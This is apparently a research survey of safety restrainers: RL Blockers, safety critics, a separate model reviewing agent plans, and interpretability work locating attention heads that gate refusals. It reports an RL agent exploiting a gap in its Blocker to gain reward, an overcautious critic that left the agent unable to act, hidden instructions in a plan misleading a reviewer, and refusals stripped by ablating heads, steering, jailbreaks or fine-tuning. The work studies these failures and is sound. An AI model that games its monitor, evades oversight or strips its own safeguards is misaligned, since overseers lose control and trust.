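Researchers in reinforcement learning have built separate restrainers and measured how well they work. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so it normally has to cause an accident before it can learn to avoid one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent even the first accident in three Atari games. They chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Then they proceeded in three steps:

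1. A person watched a new agent play for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a separate network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting some false alarms in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
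3. The Blocker took over from the person and kept watching the agent for the rest of its training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that had no Blocker but received large penalties for catastrophes, and these agents never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that its Blocker then prevented. Even after mastering the game, the agent made an attempt about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. The agent seems to have kept forgetting the danger, because it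 rarely met it, and then relearning it. This is a good argument for a separate restrainer, since a Blocker with fixed weights can't forget in this way. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never seen, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

The results in Road Runner were less reassuring. Agents can score more points there by dying at the right moment, because they then replay part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight. The agent had found this gap by trial and error, without any change to the Blocker's weights. Saunders and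 colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The agent found the gap in the Blocker because causing the catastrophe increased its reward. In Pong, by contrast, getting close to the bottom of the screen brought no reward, so the agent had no particular reason to look for a way past the Blocker.

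Human labour is another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would produce perhaps one in 100,000 observations, and the same calculation gives about 110 days. So the safer the agent is to begin with, the longer it takes to train a Blocker for it.

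The experiments covered only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to catastrophes that the agent must avoid earlier. They trained several networks to imitate the person's blocking decisions and combined them with a learned model of the environment.

### Safety critics and shields

If engineers know how the environment behaves and exactly what the agent must not do, they can build a shield instead of relying on a human overseer. The shield checks each proposed action against this knowledge and replaces the dangerous ones. Shields can come with mathematical guarantees, but few engineers could write down the necessary rules for a robot that sees through a camera.

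A safety critic learns to estimate the danger instead. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at time $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the episode ends at the first unsafe state. The critic estimates the expected discounted chance of reaching an unsafe state after the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, c_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t, a_t\right]$$

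The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to dangers further ahead. At $\gamma = 1$, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is simply the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combined a critic of this kind with two policies, which are networks that choose actions. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy only tries to reduce the risk. At each step, the agent follows the rule

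$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take a robot arm that has to pick up one block without toppling the others, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. The task policy proposes a quick grab. This has a 10% chance of toppling a block at the next step, and if it doesn't, the estimated risk from then on is 0.2. The critic's value is

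$$0.9 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.252$$

which is over the threshold, so the recovery policy takes control. It proposes pulling the arm back, with a 1% chance of toppling a block and a later risk of 0.05. This gives 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 0.054. The arm pulls back, and the task policy can try again from a better position.

A small error in the critic's estimate can reverse the decision. If it put the chance of toppling a block at 2% instead of 10%, the grab would score 0.194 and the arm would go ahead. The discount also affects the decision. A crash that is certain to happen in ten steps scores 0.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.03 at $\gamma = 0.7$, which is low enough to pass. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when they set the discount too high, the estimated risk spread over so many states that the critic could barely separate safe states from unsafe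 ones.

The Recovery RL paper tested its method on six simulated tasks and a surgical research robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. It compared the method with five earlier ones that train a single policy for both reward and safety. Four of these used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly tested whether a critic works better as a separate gate or as a term in the agent's own objective. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the physical robot.

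The researchers pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on examples of violations before the agent began its task. Performance was much worse without this pretraining, but freezing both parts afterwards did much less harm, so a restrainer can remain largely effective without learning alongside the agent. The task policy must still learn what happens to its proposals. The researchers recorded each outcome as the result of the action the task policy had proposed, even when the recovery policy had replaced it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

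When violations did occur, the recovery policy was usually already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a person in such cases instead. An unsafe state also ended the episode in all of these tasks, so the task policy lost any chance of further reward. Unlike the Road Runner agent, it therefore had little incentive to find dangers the critic missed, and the results don't show how well the method would work when violations increase reward.

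### Caution and unfamiliar states

Another critic from the same year shows how the threshold trades safety against performance. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic on an easier version of a task, then used it to rule out risky actions while the agent learned a harder version. In one simulated task, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It took the detour at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it.

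The critic was overcautious when a simulated hand had to rotate a cube. The restrained hand dropped the cube less often than an unrestrained one but did worse at the task. If the critic ruled out every action, the agent took the one with the lowest estimated risk, which usually steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode. This is a mild form of the paralysis that vetoes can cause.

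Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its risk limit, but only if the critic is exactly right and its training data cover every state and action that the agent will meet later. The second condition is hard to meet because an agent learning something new will enter new situations. The critic still outputs a number for an unfamiliar state, with no indication of how little experience it is based on. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

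*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the exact solution of a simple system. Srinivasan and colleagues' method found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Training a critic to overestimate risk only partly solves the problem, because its estimates may be too high only on average. If two states both have a true risk of 0.3 and the critic estimates 0.5 and 0.15, its average estimate of 0.325 is too high, but a threshold of 0.2 would still wrongly treat the second state as safe.

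### A second call to the language model

For agents built on language models, the separate part could be a probe or classifier on the model's activations, or another call to a language model. Herd proposes the second option in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. When the paper was written, the best-known language-model agent was AutoGPT, which calls a model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out with software tools. Under Herd's proposal, an agent would send its plan, before acting, to a fresh instance of the model that had no part in the planning. Scripted prompts would direct this instance to describe how the plan might fail and what its worst side effect could be. Further instances would estimate how likely each problem is. If the estimates were too high, the agent would revise the plan or ask a person.

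Herd argues that developers would have a reason to adopt a separate reviewer, because a reviewer that catches dangerous plans can also catch plans that won't work. The reviewer is independent in that it hasn't seen the reasoning behind the plan, so that reasoning can't persuade it to accept a bad plan. The plan's own text could still influence the reviewer, since it may contain a misleading description or hidden instructions.

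The harder problem is that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the planner. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful and a reviewer misses 10% of those. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, only 0.1% of all plans are harmful and get through. Now suppose half of the harmful plans come from a blind spot that the planner and reviewer share, so the reviewer misses all of them. The figure rises to 0.55%, and the review prevents less than half of the harm. Adding reviewers of the same kind would not help much, because the 0.5% from the shared blind spot would still get through. Shared mistakes were an advantage for vetoes because they let more good plans through, but here they account for most of the harmful plans that the review misses.

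Herd suggests using different language models as reviewers and breaking the review into many small questions. As evidence that such structure helps, he cites a method that has a model explore and evaluate several lines of thought. The method raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. But the planner can use the same method, so it doesn't necessarily give the reviewer an advantage. Herd offers no experiments on the review itself and doesn't think it reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He would combine it with human review and explicit safety instructions.

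He also argues that an agent without further reinforcement learning is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewer. Critics doubted that developers would forgo such training, and developers now do train language-model agents this way. They could still leave the reviewer out of that training and use it only after deployment. Even then, Herd expects indirect pressure from the developers, who will want to loosen a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans.

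## How a restraining component is identified, and what the tests prove

Developers who add a Blocker or a reviewer to an agent know where it is and what it can block, but researchers have to search for a restrainer that training has produced on its own. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers can either break a network into components and work out what each one does, or start with a role and look for a component that fills it. Searches for restrainers mostly work the second way. Anyone who scores a thousand attention heads for how much they promote refusal will get a highest-scoring head, even in a network with no distinct restrainer. The ranking is therefore evidence of a restrainer only if the top head passes further tests that it could have failed.

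*How Alignment Routes* (Gregory Frank) reports a search that includes several such tests. Frank has since revised the paper, and the revisions show how easy it is to claim too much from a search like this.

### Four measurements in Qwen3-8B

Frank's main case is Qwen3-8B, an open chat model from Alibaba with 1,152 attention heads. It refuses or sidesteps some questions about Chinese politics. He used 120 pairs of questions on 15 topics. Each pair has a sensitive question and a control question with the same structure, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

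He proposes that the model handles sensitive questions in three stages. By about layer 16, it has detected the sensitive content. A gate head then reads the detection signal and starts the refusal process by writing a vector to the residual stream. Amplifier heads in later layers respond to this vector by pushing harder towards refusal.

The first measurement, direct logit attribution, asks how strongly each head's output pushes straight towards a refusal. If $o_h$ is the head's output, rescaled as the model's final normalisation step would rescale it, and $u$ stands for the weights that turn the residual stream into a token's logit, then

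$$\text{attribution}_h = (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}}) \cdot o_h$$

The head that Frank eventually identified as the gate, head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17), ranks only 292nd of 1,152 by this measure. Changing which tokens count as a refusal or an answer only moves it between 277th and 314th.

The low rank doesn't rule the head out, because attribution measures only the direct path from a head to the output. Suppose a gate writes 0.1 towards refusal, and three later heads each write 2 if they detect the gate's vector and 0 if they don't. The gate's attribution is 0.1 out of 6.1, but removing the gate would remove all 6.1.

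The other measurements therefore change something in the network and record the result. For the second and third, Frank had the model answer the control question, then measured the probability the model assigned to that answer after each question in the pair. Let $\ell(p)$ be the answer's average surprise per token after question $p$ (the negative log-likelihood, in nats). The answer about the Berlin Wall has a higher surprise after the question about Tiananmen Square, and the gap is $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$, where $s$ is the sensitive question and $c$ is the control.

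The second measurement is a directional intervention. It finds the part of a head's activation $z$ that lies along a chosen direction $q$ and subtracts five times that part:

$$z' = z - 5\,(z \cdot q)\,q$$

Subtracting a head's contribution once would remove it, but the test subtracts it five times, which reverses it and makes it four times as strong. The test therefore shows how the model reacts to a large change and is weaker evidence of what the head normally contributes. For this reason, Frank avoids calling it a removal. The head with the largest effect was L22.H7, five layers after the gate.

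The third measurement is activation interchange, the swap that the first section called patching. Frank ran it on the ten heads that had ranked highest in the directional test on a smaller set of prompts. For each head $h$, he measured

$$N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

The arrow means that the head's activation comes from the other question. $N_h$ measures necessity, or how much easier the control answer becomes after the sensitive question when the head's activation comes from the harmless control question. $S_h$ measures sufficiency, or how much harder the control answer becomes after the control question when the head's activation comes from the sensitive one. L17.H17 had the strongest combination of the two, with a necessity of 1.13% of the gap and a sufficiency of 0.34%.

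These effects are small. If the surprise were 1 nat per token after the control question and 3 after the sensitive one, swapping this head would lower the 3 to about 2.98, or raise the 1 to about 1.01. But the effects are very unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' scores 10,000 times, and no head reached L17.H17's combined score in any run.

In the fourth measurement, a knockout, Frank set the gate's activation to zero and recalculated the attribution of six later heads. Five of them pushed less towards refusal, and the sixth pushed more. The largest drop, in L22.H7, was 0.028, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.037. The smallest was 0.002, and its interval came close to zero. In a smaller comparison on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened later heads by 10.5% on average. Knocking out each of ten randomly chosen heads from similar depths weakened them by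 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

### What necessity and sufficiency can establish

Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a likely trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a likely amplifier. How well these labels fit depends on how the network combines its signals. Suppose two heads, A and B, both read the question and are active when it is sensitive.

| Rule for refusing | A removed from a sensitive question | A's signal added to a control question |
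|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Refuses, so A is not necessary | Refuses, so A is sufficient |
| Both heads must be active | Answers, so A is necessary | Answers, so A is not sufficient |

A test for necessity would miss both heads under the first rule, and both would look like amplifiers under the second, although they read the question directly.

The swaps measure whether text about the Berlin Wall becomes more likely after a question about Tiananmen Square. A harder problem is that a head that only carried the question's topic would also change this likelihood, so it could pass both tests without having anything to do with refusal. Refusals are also rare in this set of questions. Three automated judges counted 9 in 120 answers, 8 of them on Tiananmen Square. In a separate run, two human raters marked 22 and 44 of the 120 answers as refusals, which suggests that this model's refusals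 are hard to distinguish from its evasions.

Frank's other evidence makes it less likely that the head only detects the topic, since knocking it out weakens later heads that push towards refusal. Comparing the knockout's effect across topics would test this more directly. The model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen Square and gave factual answers to all eight about Hong Kong. Both topics are Chinese and political, so if the head controls refusal, knocking it out should have a much larger effect on the Tiananmen questions.

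The gate is also only one of the routes. *How Alignment Routes* reports that swapping whole feed-forward blocks had effects of 5.2 to 8.7 for the top blocks on an internal measure of the sensitive signal, compared with about 2 for the gate. This is not surprising, because a feed-forward block is much larger than a single head. But the gate still mattered on the questions where feed-forward blocks contributed most, so the two seem to work in parallel.

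### The same search in Phi and Gemma

Frank applied all four measurements to two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The gate's necessity was higher in both.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Later heads that the knockout weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L13.H2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

One of the other two heads in Phi became stronger, and the other showed no clear change. The third head in Gemma became slightly stronger. In these two models, the same head also had the largest effect in the directional test, so the methods agree better than in Qwen. The gates are a third to halfway through the layers in all three models, which is consistent with a component that reads what earlier layers have detected and influences later ones.

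### Taking the gate out

None of this shows that the gate controls what the model writes. A component passes the removal test from the first section only if the model stops refusing when the component is removed, and Phi's refusals barely depend on its gate. Frank gave Phi 30 prompts that it normally refuses and counted the refusals automatically.

| Removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 30 |
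|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| The gate head | 30 |
| The band of heads in the gate's layer | 28 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 18 |

A test with only 30 prompts could show no change even if removing the gate eliminated up to about 10% of refusals. The gate may therefore have some effect on behaviour, but removing it clearly does not turn refusal off. In Gemma, removing even the whole set of heads only reduced the number of refusals from 30 to 29.

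Automated counts of refusals can be unreliable, and Frank later had people score part of a larger test. He generated 720 responses from Phi, using 120 prompts under six conditions. Two raters, who did not know which condition a response came from, judged 198 of them, 33 for each condition. They agreed on 194, and a third rater settled the other four. The unmodified model refused all 33 times, the model without its gate refused 32 times, and the model without the group of 26 heads refused 14 times.

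Removing a group of ten heads from several layers worked about as well as removing the 26. On the prompts that raters had scored both with and without the heads, removing the ten eliminated 11 of 15 refusals, and removing the 26 eliminated 15 of 25. Neither removal produced a new refusal on these prompts. Frank reduced the design to 198 responses after the first rater had scored 320, but he chose the subset without looking at the responses or their scores, so this is unlikely to have favoured any result.

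Phi's refusals therefore depend on a group of between 1% and 3% of its 768 heads. That share is similar to the one in Llama-2, where 35 of 1,057 components suppressed forbidden answers. This partly supports both of the first two positions, because the restraint is spread across several heads but not across the whole model.

None of the six conditions removed a random group of ten or 26 heads, so some of the lost refusals might come from general damage to the model. The raters also recorded only whether the model refused. A response that doesn't refuse may still be evasive or useless, so the ratings don't show whether the restrained ability works, which is what the removal test is meant to check.

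Changing a direction has a much stronger effect than removing the gate. Frank steered Qwen away from its signal for sensitive questions, at the layer where it detects them. As he increased the strength, Qwen went from refusing all eight Tiananmen questions to refusing none, and the automated judges rated the final answers as factual. This agrees with Tan's experiment on the refusal direction in Gemma, but neither experiment shows which components made the decision.

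### What the revision changed

The April 2026 version of the paper claimed a recurring gate in nine models. The current version covers twelve models from six developers but claims the full pattern of gate and later heads only for Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. For the other nine, it names candidate heads but includes no knockout and no test of what the models write.

The candidate is the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, which can be high even if one of the two is negative. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one screening method picked a head with a necessity of 1.3%, and another picked a different head with a necessity of 2.0%. The second head's sufficiency was slightly negative, so it is not a trigger by Frank's definition.

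The position of some candidates is another reason for doubt. In Mistral 7B and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the candidate is in the last layer. No attention heads come after it, so it can't be a gate that sets off later amplifiers, though it may still affect the answer in some other way.

Frank also corrected the account of the three main models. An earlier version counted five amplifiers in Gemma and reported that the knockout weakened three of them. Two of the five come before the gate, including one of the three reported as weakened. A change in layer 13 can't affect a head in layer 12, but the head's attribution changed because the final normalisation step rescales every component's contribution by the size of the whole residual stream, which the knockout had altered. The current version no longer counts the two heads that come before the gate.

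Another correction concerns Qwen's gate. Among heads up to layer 17, it makes the second-largest contribution to the signal that separates sensitive questions from controls, but by the output it is no longer near the top. Its rank falls because more heads enter the ranking, while its own contribution stays the same. An earlier version mistook the drop for evidence that later heads amplify the gate's signal. Only the knockout provides evidence that later heads depend on the gate.

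### Probes that succeed on shuffled labels

Frank's account begins with detection, and the usual evidence for detection is a probe. Probes trained to distinguish sensitive political questions from controls reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on the same activations with shuffled labels, which contained nothing meaningful to learn.

A probe can usually divide a few hundred prompts into any two groups, because the vectors it reads have thousands of dimensions. Similarly, a straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie on one line. A perfect score on the prompts a probe was trained on is therefore almost no evidence of what the network represents.

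Testing a probe on a topic left out of its training can show whether it detects something the topics share. *How Alignment Routes* reports training probes on all but one of the political categories and testing them on the remaining one. Probes trained on the true labels kept an accuracy of 91% to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. This is good evidence that the models represent something common to the sensitive topics, but a researcher who uses such a probe to locate a restraining component still has to intervene on the model to test whether that component restrains it.

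### Self-repair after ablation

Interventions can mislead too, because other parts of the network may compensate for what the experimenter removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training.

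Self-repair makes a restrainer look less important than it is. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The paper ablates these heads one at a time, then measures a probe's refusal score and how often attacks on the model succeed. It lists self-repair as one limit on how well ablation can work as a fix.

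A network can compensate in at least two ways, which an ordinary ablation can't distinguish. Suppose a gate adds 4 to a refusal signal and the other parts add 3.

- A backup is silent while the gate works and adds 2 when the gate is gone. The signal falls from 7 to 5.
- A counterweight always subtracts half of what the gate writes. It subtracts 2 while the gate works and nothing afterwards. The signal falls from 5 to 3.

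In both cases, removing the gate lowers the total by only 2, although the gate wrote 4, because the other part's contribution rises by 2. The experimenter can tell the cases apart by weakening the gate gradually. A counterweight weakens in proportion, while a backup triggered by the gate's failure does nothing at first and then switches on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four chat models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these core neurons to a series of values. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the neuron's normal activity, 0 is midway between its values on a true statement and the matching false one, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. For each later direction $r$, they fitted a straight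 line to its contribution to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A later direction is a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, and a relay, which passes the signal on, if its slope is positive. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted two intermediate doses fairly well. The size of a slope correlated with how closely the core neuron's output weights matched the weights with which the later direction reads the stream, so much of the compensation seems to be built into the weights before any ablation.

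The dose scale also shows a problem with setting a component to zero. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a harmful request and 4 on the matching harmless one, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to zero on the harmful request gives a dose of −5, whereas swapping in the harmless value gives −1. Zeroing therefore reverses and exaggerates the signal it was meant to remove. Replacing the 6 with the average of 5 would remove only the difference between the two requests.

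A counterweight, which pushes against another part in proportion to that part's activity, comes close to being a restraining component. GPT-2's copy-suppression head behaves like this, suppressing less when researchers ablate the heads that copy. The same mechanism may therefore look like repair in one experiment and restraint in another.

It is too early to explain all self-repair this way. Ahmad and colleagues studied verdicts on factual statements and chose directions whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Earlier work concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. The refusal features that seemed dormant until researchers suppressed others look more like backups, and nobody has shown that they follow the same pattern.

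### Small prompt sets and large models

With few prompts, the choice of a component can depend on chance. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Frank's leading candidate was in layer 13 when he used 16 pairs and in layer 27 when he used 120. The gate he found in Qwen with 24 pairs was more stable, and he confirmed it on sets of 32 and 120. The three strongest amplifiers also stayed the same, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed with the prompts. Tan's eight heads in Gemma failed in a similar way.

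Larger models pose a different difficulty because their single-head effects are weaker. *How Alignment Routes* gives figures for four pairs of smaller and larger models.

| Models | Directional effect (nats per token) | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |
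| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |

The directional effect shrinks by a factor of nearly 60 in the last pair. Necessity falls less steeply, except in Qwen3, where it rises. An earlier version concluded that swaps are the only reliable way to find a gate in a large model.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The directional effect is an absolute amount, while necessity is a share of the gap between the two questions. If the gap is smaller in a larger model, the directional effect falls even when the head's share stays the same. The two columns also often describe different heads. Each necessity figure is for the best of several candidates, so it would tend to be above zero even if no head mattered. Frank calibrated the score against chance only for Qwen3-8B. The safest reading is that a weak single-head effect in a large model doesn't show that the model lacks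 a restraining mechanism. Researchers may have to test groups of heads instead, as Frank did in Phi.

### Evidence that would identify a restrainer

Suppose a researcher suspects that ten heads in a model hold back harmful answers. The researcher could guard against the failures that Tan and Frank ran into by choosing the heads on one set of requests and testing them on another, with new topics and wording. Removing random groups of ten heads from the same layers would show how much of the effect of removing the suspected heads comes from general damage to the model.

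The researcher should then vary the heads' activity in steps within its normal range. Refusals should weaken as the activity moves towards its level on harmless requests, and return when the researcher restores it. Raising the activity on harmless requests should produce refusals. If it doesn't, the heads may need a signal from elsewhere, as when two heads must both be active. Recording the other parts' activity at each step would show whether backups or counterweights are hiding some of the effect.

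Researchers need to read the responses as well as count the refusals. With the heads removed, the model should competently answer the requests it used to refuse and do as well as before on unrelated tasks. Arditi and colleagues came close to this standard for the refusal direction, but they did not identify the components that produce it. Frank has identified some of those components but has weaker evidence about what the model can do without them. Nobody has yet met the standard for an identified set of heads. The test also needs more than 30 prompts. Even if no refusals are lost, a researcher needs about 300 prompts to rule out a loss of more than 1%.

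Predicting behaviour would be a harder test still. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Frank checked whether the change in an internal signal predicted which of Phi's refusals would disappear. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions. Within a condition it was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero, although most conditions had too little variation for a good estimate. He could use the signal to predict roughly which interventions would weaken refusal, but not which requests Phi would then answer.

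## Whether detecting a problem leads to restraint

A network can detect a problem and still carry on. Researchers have found trained models in which a probe detects the problem but the model's behaviour hardly reflects it. In some cases nothing seems to carry the signal to the output, and in others a later component counteracts it. In one well-studied case, the network runs its check before it has computed the right answer.

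### Harmful requests that a model recognises and answers

Most experiments on refusal compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. A direction computed this way could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

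They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat model receives each request inside a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the request and mark where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by which average it resembled more:

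$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests that it went on to answer mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those for other requests that it answers. For harmless requests that the model refused, the activations first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for other refused requests. The activations therefore mainly track harm at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later. Leaving out the template tokens lowered Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, so these tokens also affect behaviour.

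Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions cause refusals, the researchers distinguished them by appending a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the normal answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes negative replies more likely.

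The 94% result shows that the harm signal can still trigger refusal, although the effect was much weaker in Llama-2 and Qwen2. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that without the heads that encode refusal, even very large increases in the harm signal produced no refusals. This suggests that the signal acts through a separate refusal mechanism and has little effect without it. The signal's effect can also fade before reaching the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model that detects harm similarly across languages but refuses more often in some than in others. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 briefly raised the scores of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers.

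Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, can interfere with either detection or refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some lowered the refusal score while the request still scored as harmful. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself, so in those cases the detector failed too.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score barely changed. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar result for the refusal representation. If that is right, the fine-tuning changed something after the refusal signal and did not just cut the link between harm and refusal.

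### Political questions and four kinds of answer

Censorship provides a similar test without dangerous requests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026) compared what open models detect with how they respond. Frank trained each probe on five sensitive Chinese political topics and tested it on a sixth. Human raters also classified 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and could place an answer in more than one category.

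| Model | Probe accuracy on new topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Frank concludes that detection comes easily and that later training determines what a model does with it, which he calls routing. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because its accuracies come from each model's best layer, which he chose after seeing the results. When accuracy is averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers, it is 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi, but stays close to the best-layer figure for the other two models. Detection was therefore more robust in the two models that mostly produced propaganda, and weaker detection in GLM-4 and Phi might explain part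 of the difference in what the models produced.

Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids this problem. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the same developer as GLM-4, accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its weights hold the same facts in both cases, so the language of the question must affect whether the model uses them.

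Frank's clearest example of detection without any restraint is Yi-1.5-9B, which encodes the political topics but refused none of the English questions. However, he left Yi out of his main results because of problems with its data, and it is not among the eight models he tested on new topics.

Frank also removed the direction that separates sensitive questions from ordinary ones. In Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In this model, the direction apparently carries knowledge of the subject as well as the signal that it is sensitive, so removing it also impairs the model's ability to answer accurately. He reports better results for three other models, but the share of accurate answers rose only from 46.9% to 53.1%, or two answers out of 32.

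### Arithmetic errors that a model has the means to catch

A monitor can also fail because it checks the wrong thing. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small chat models to judge whether worked solutions to word problems were valid. Some solutions contained one wrong number, for example 5 + 8 = 16 followed by the statement that Jane has 13 apples. Others repeated the error in the final answer, so that Jane had 16 apples. A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one.

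| Model | One wrong number | Same wrong number twice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models gave the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves, but they did not use this ability to check the solution.

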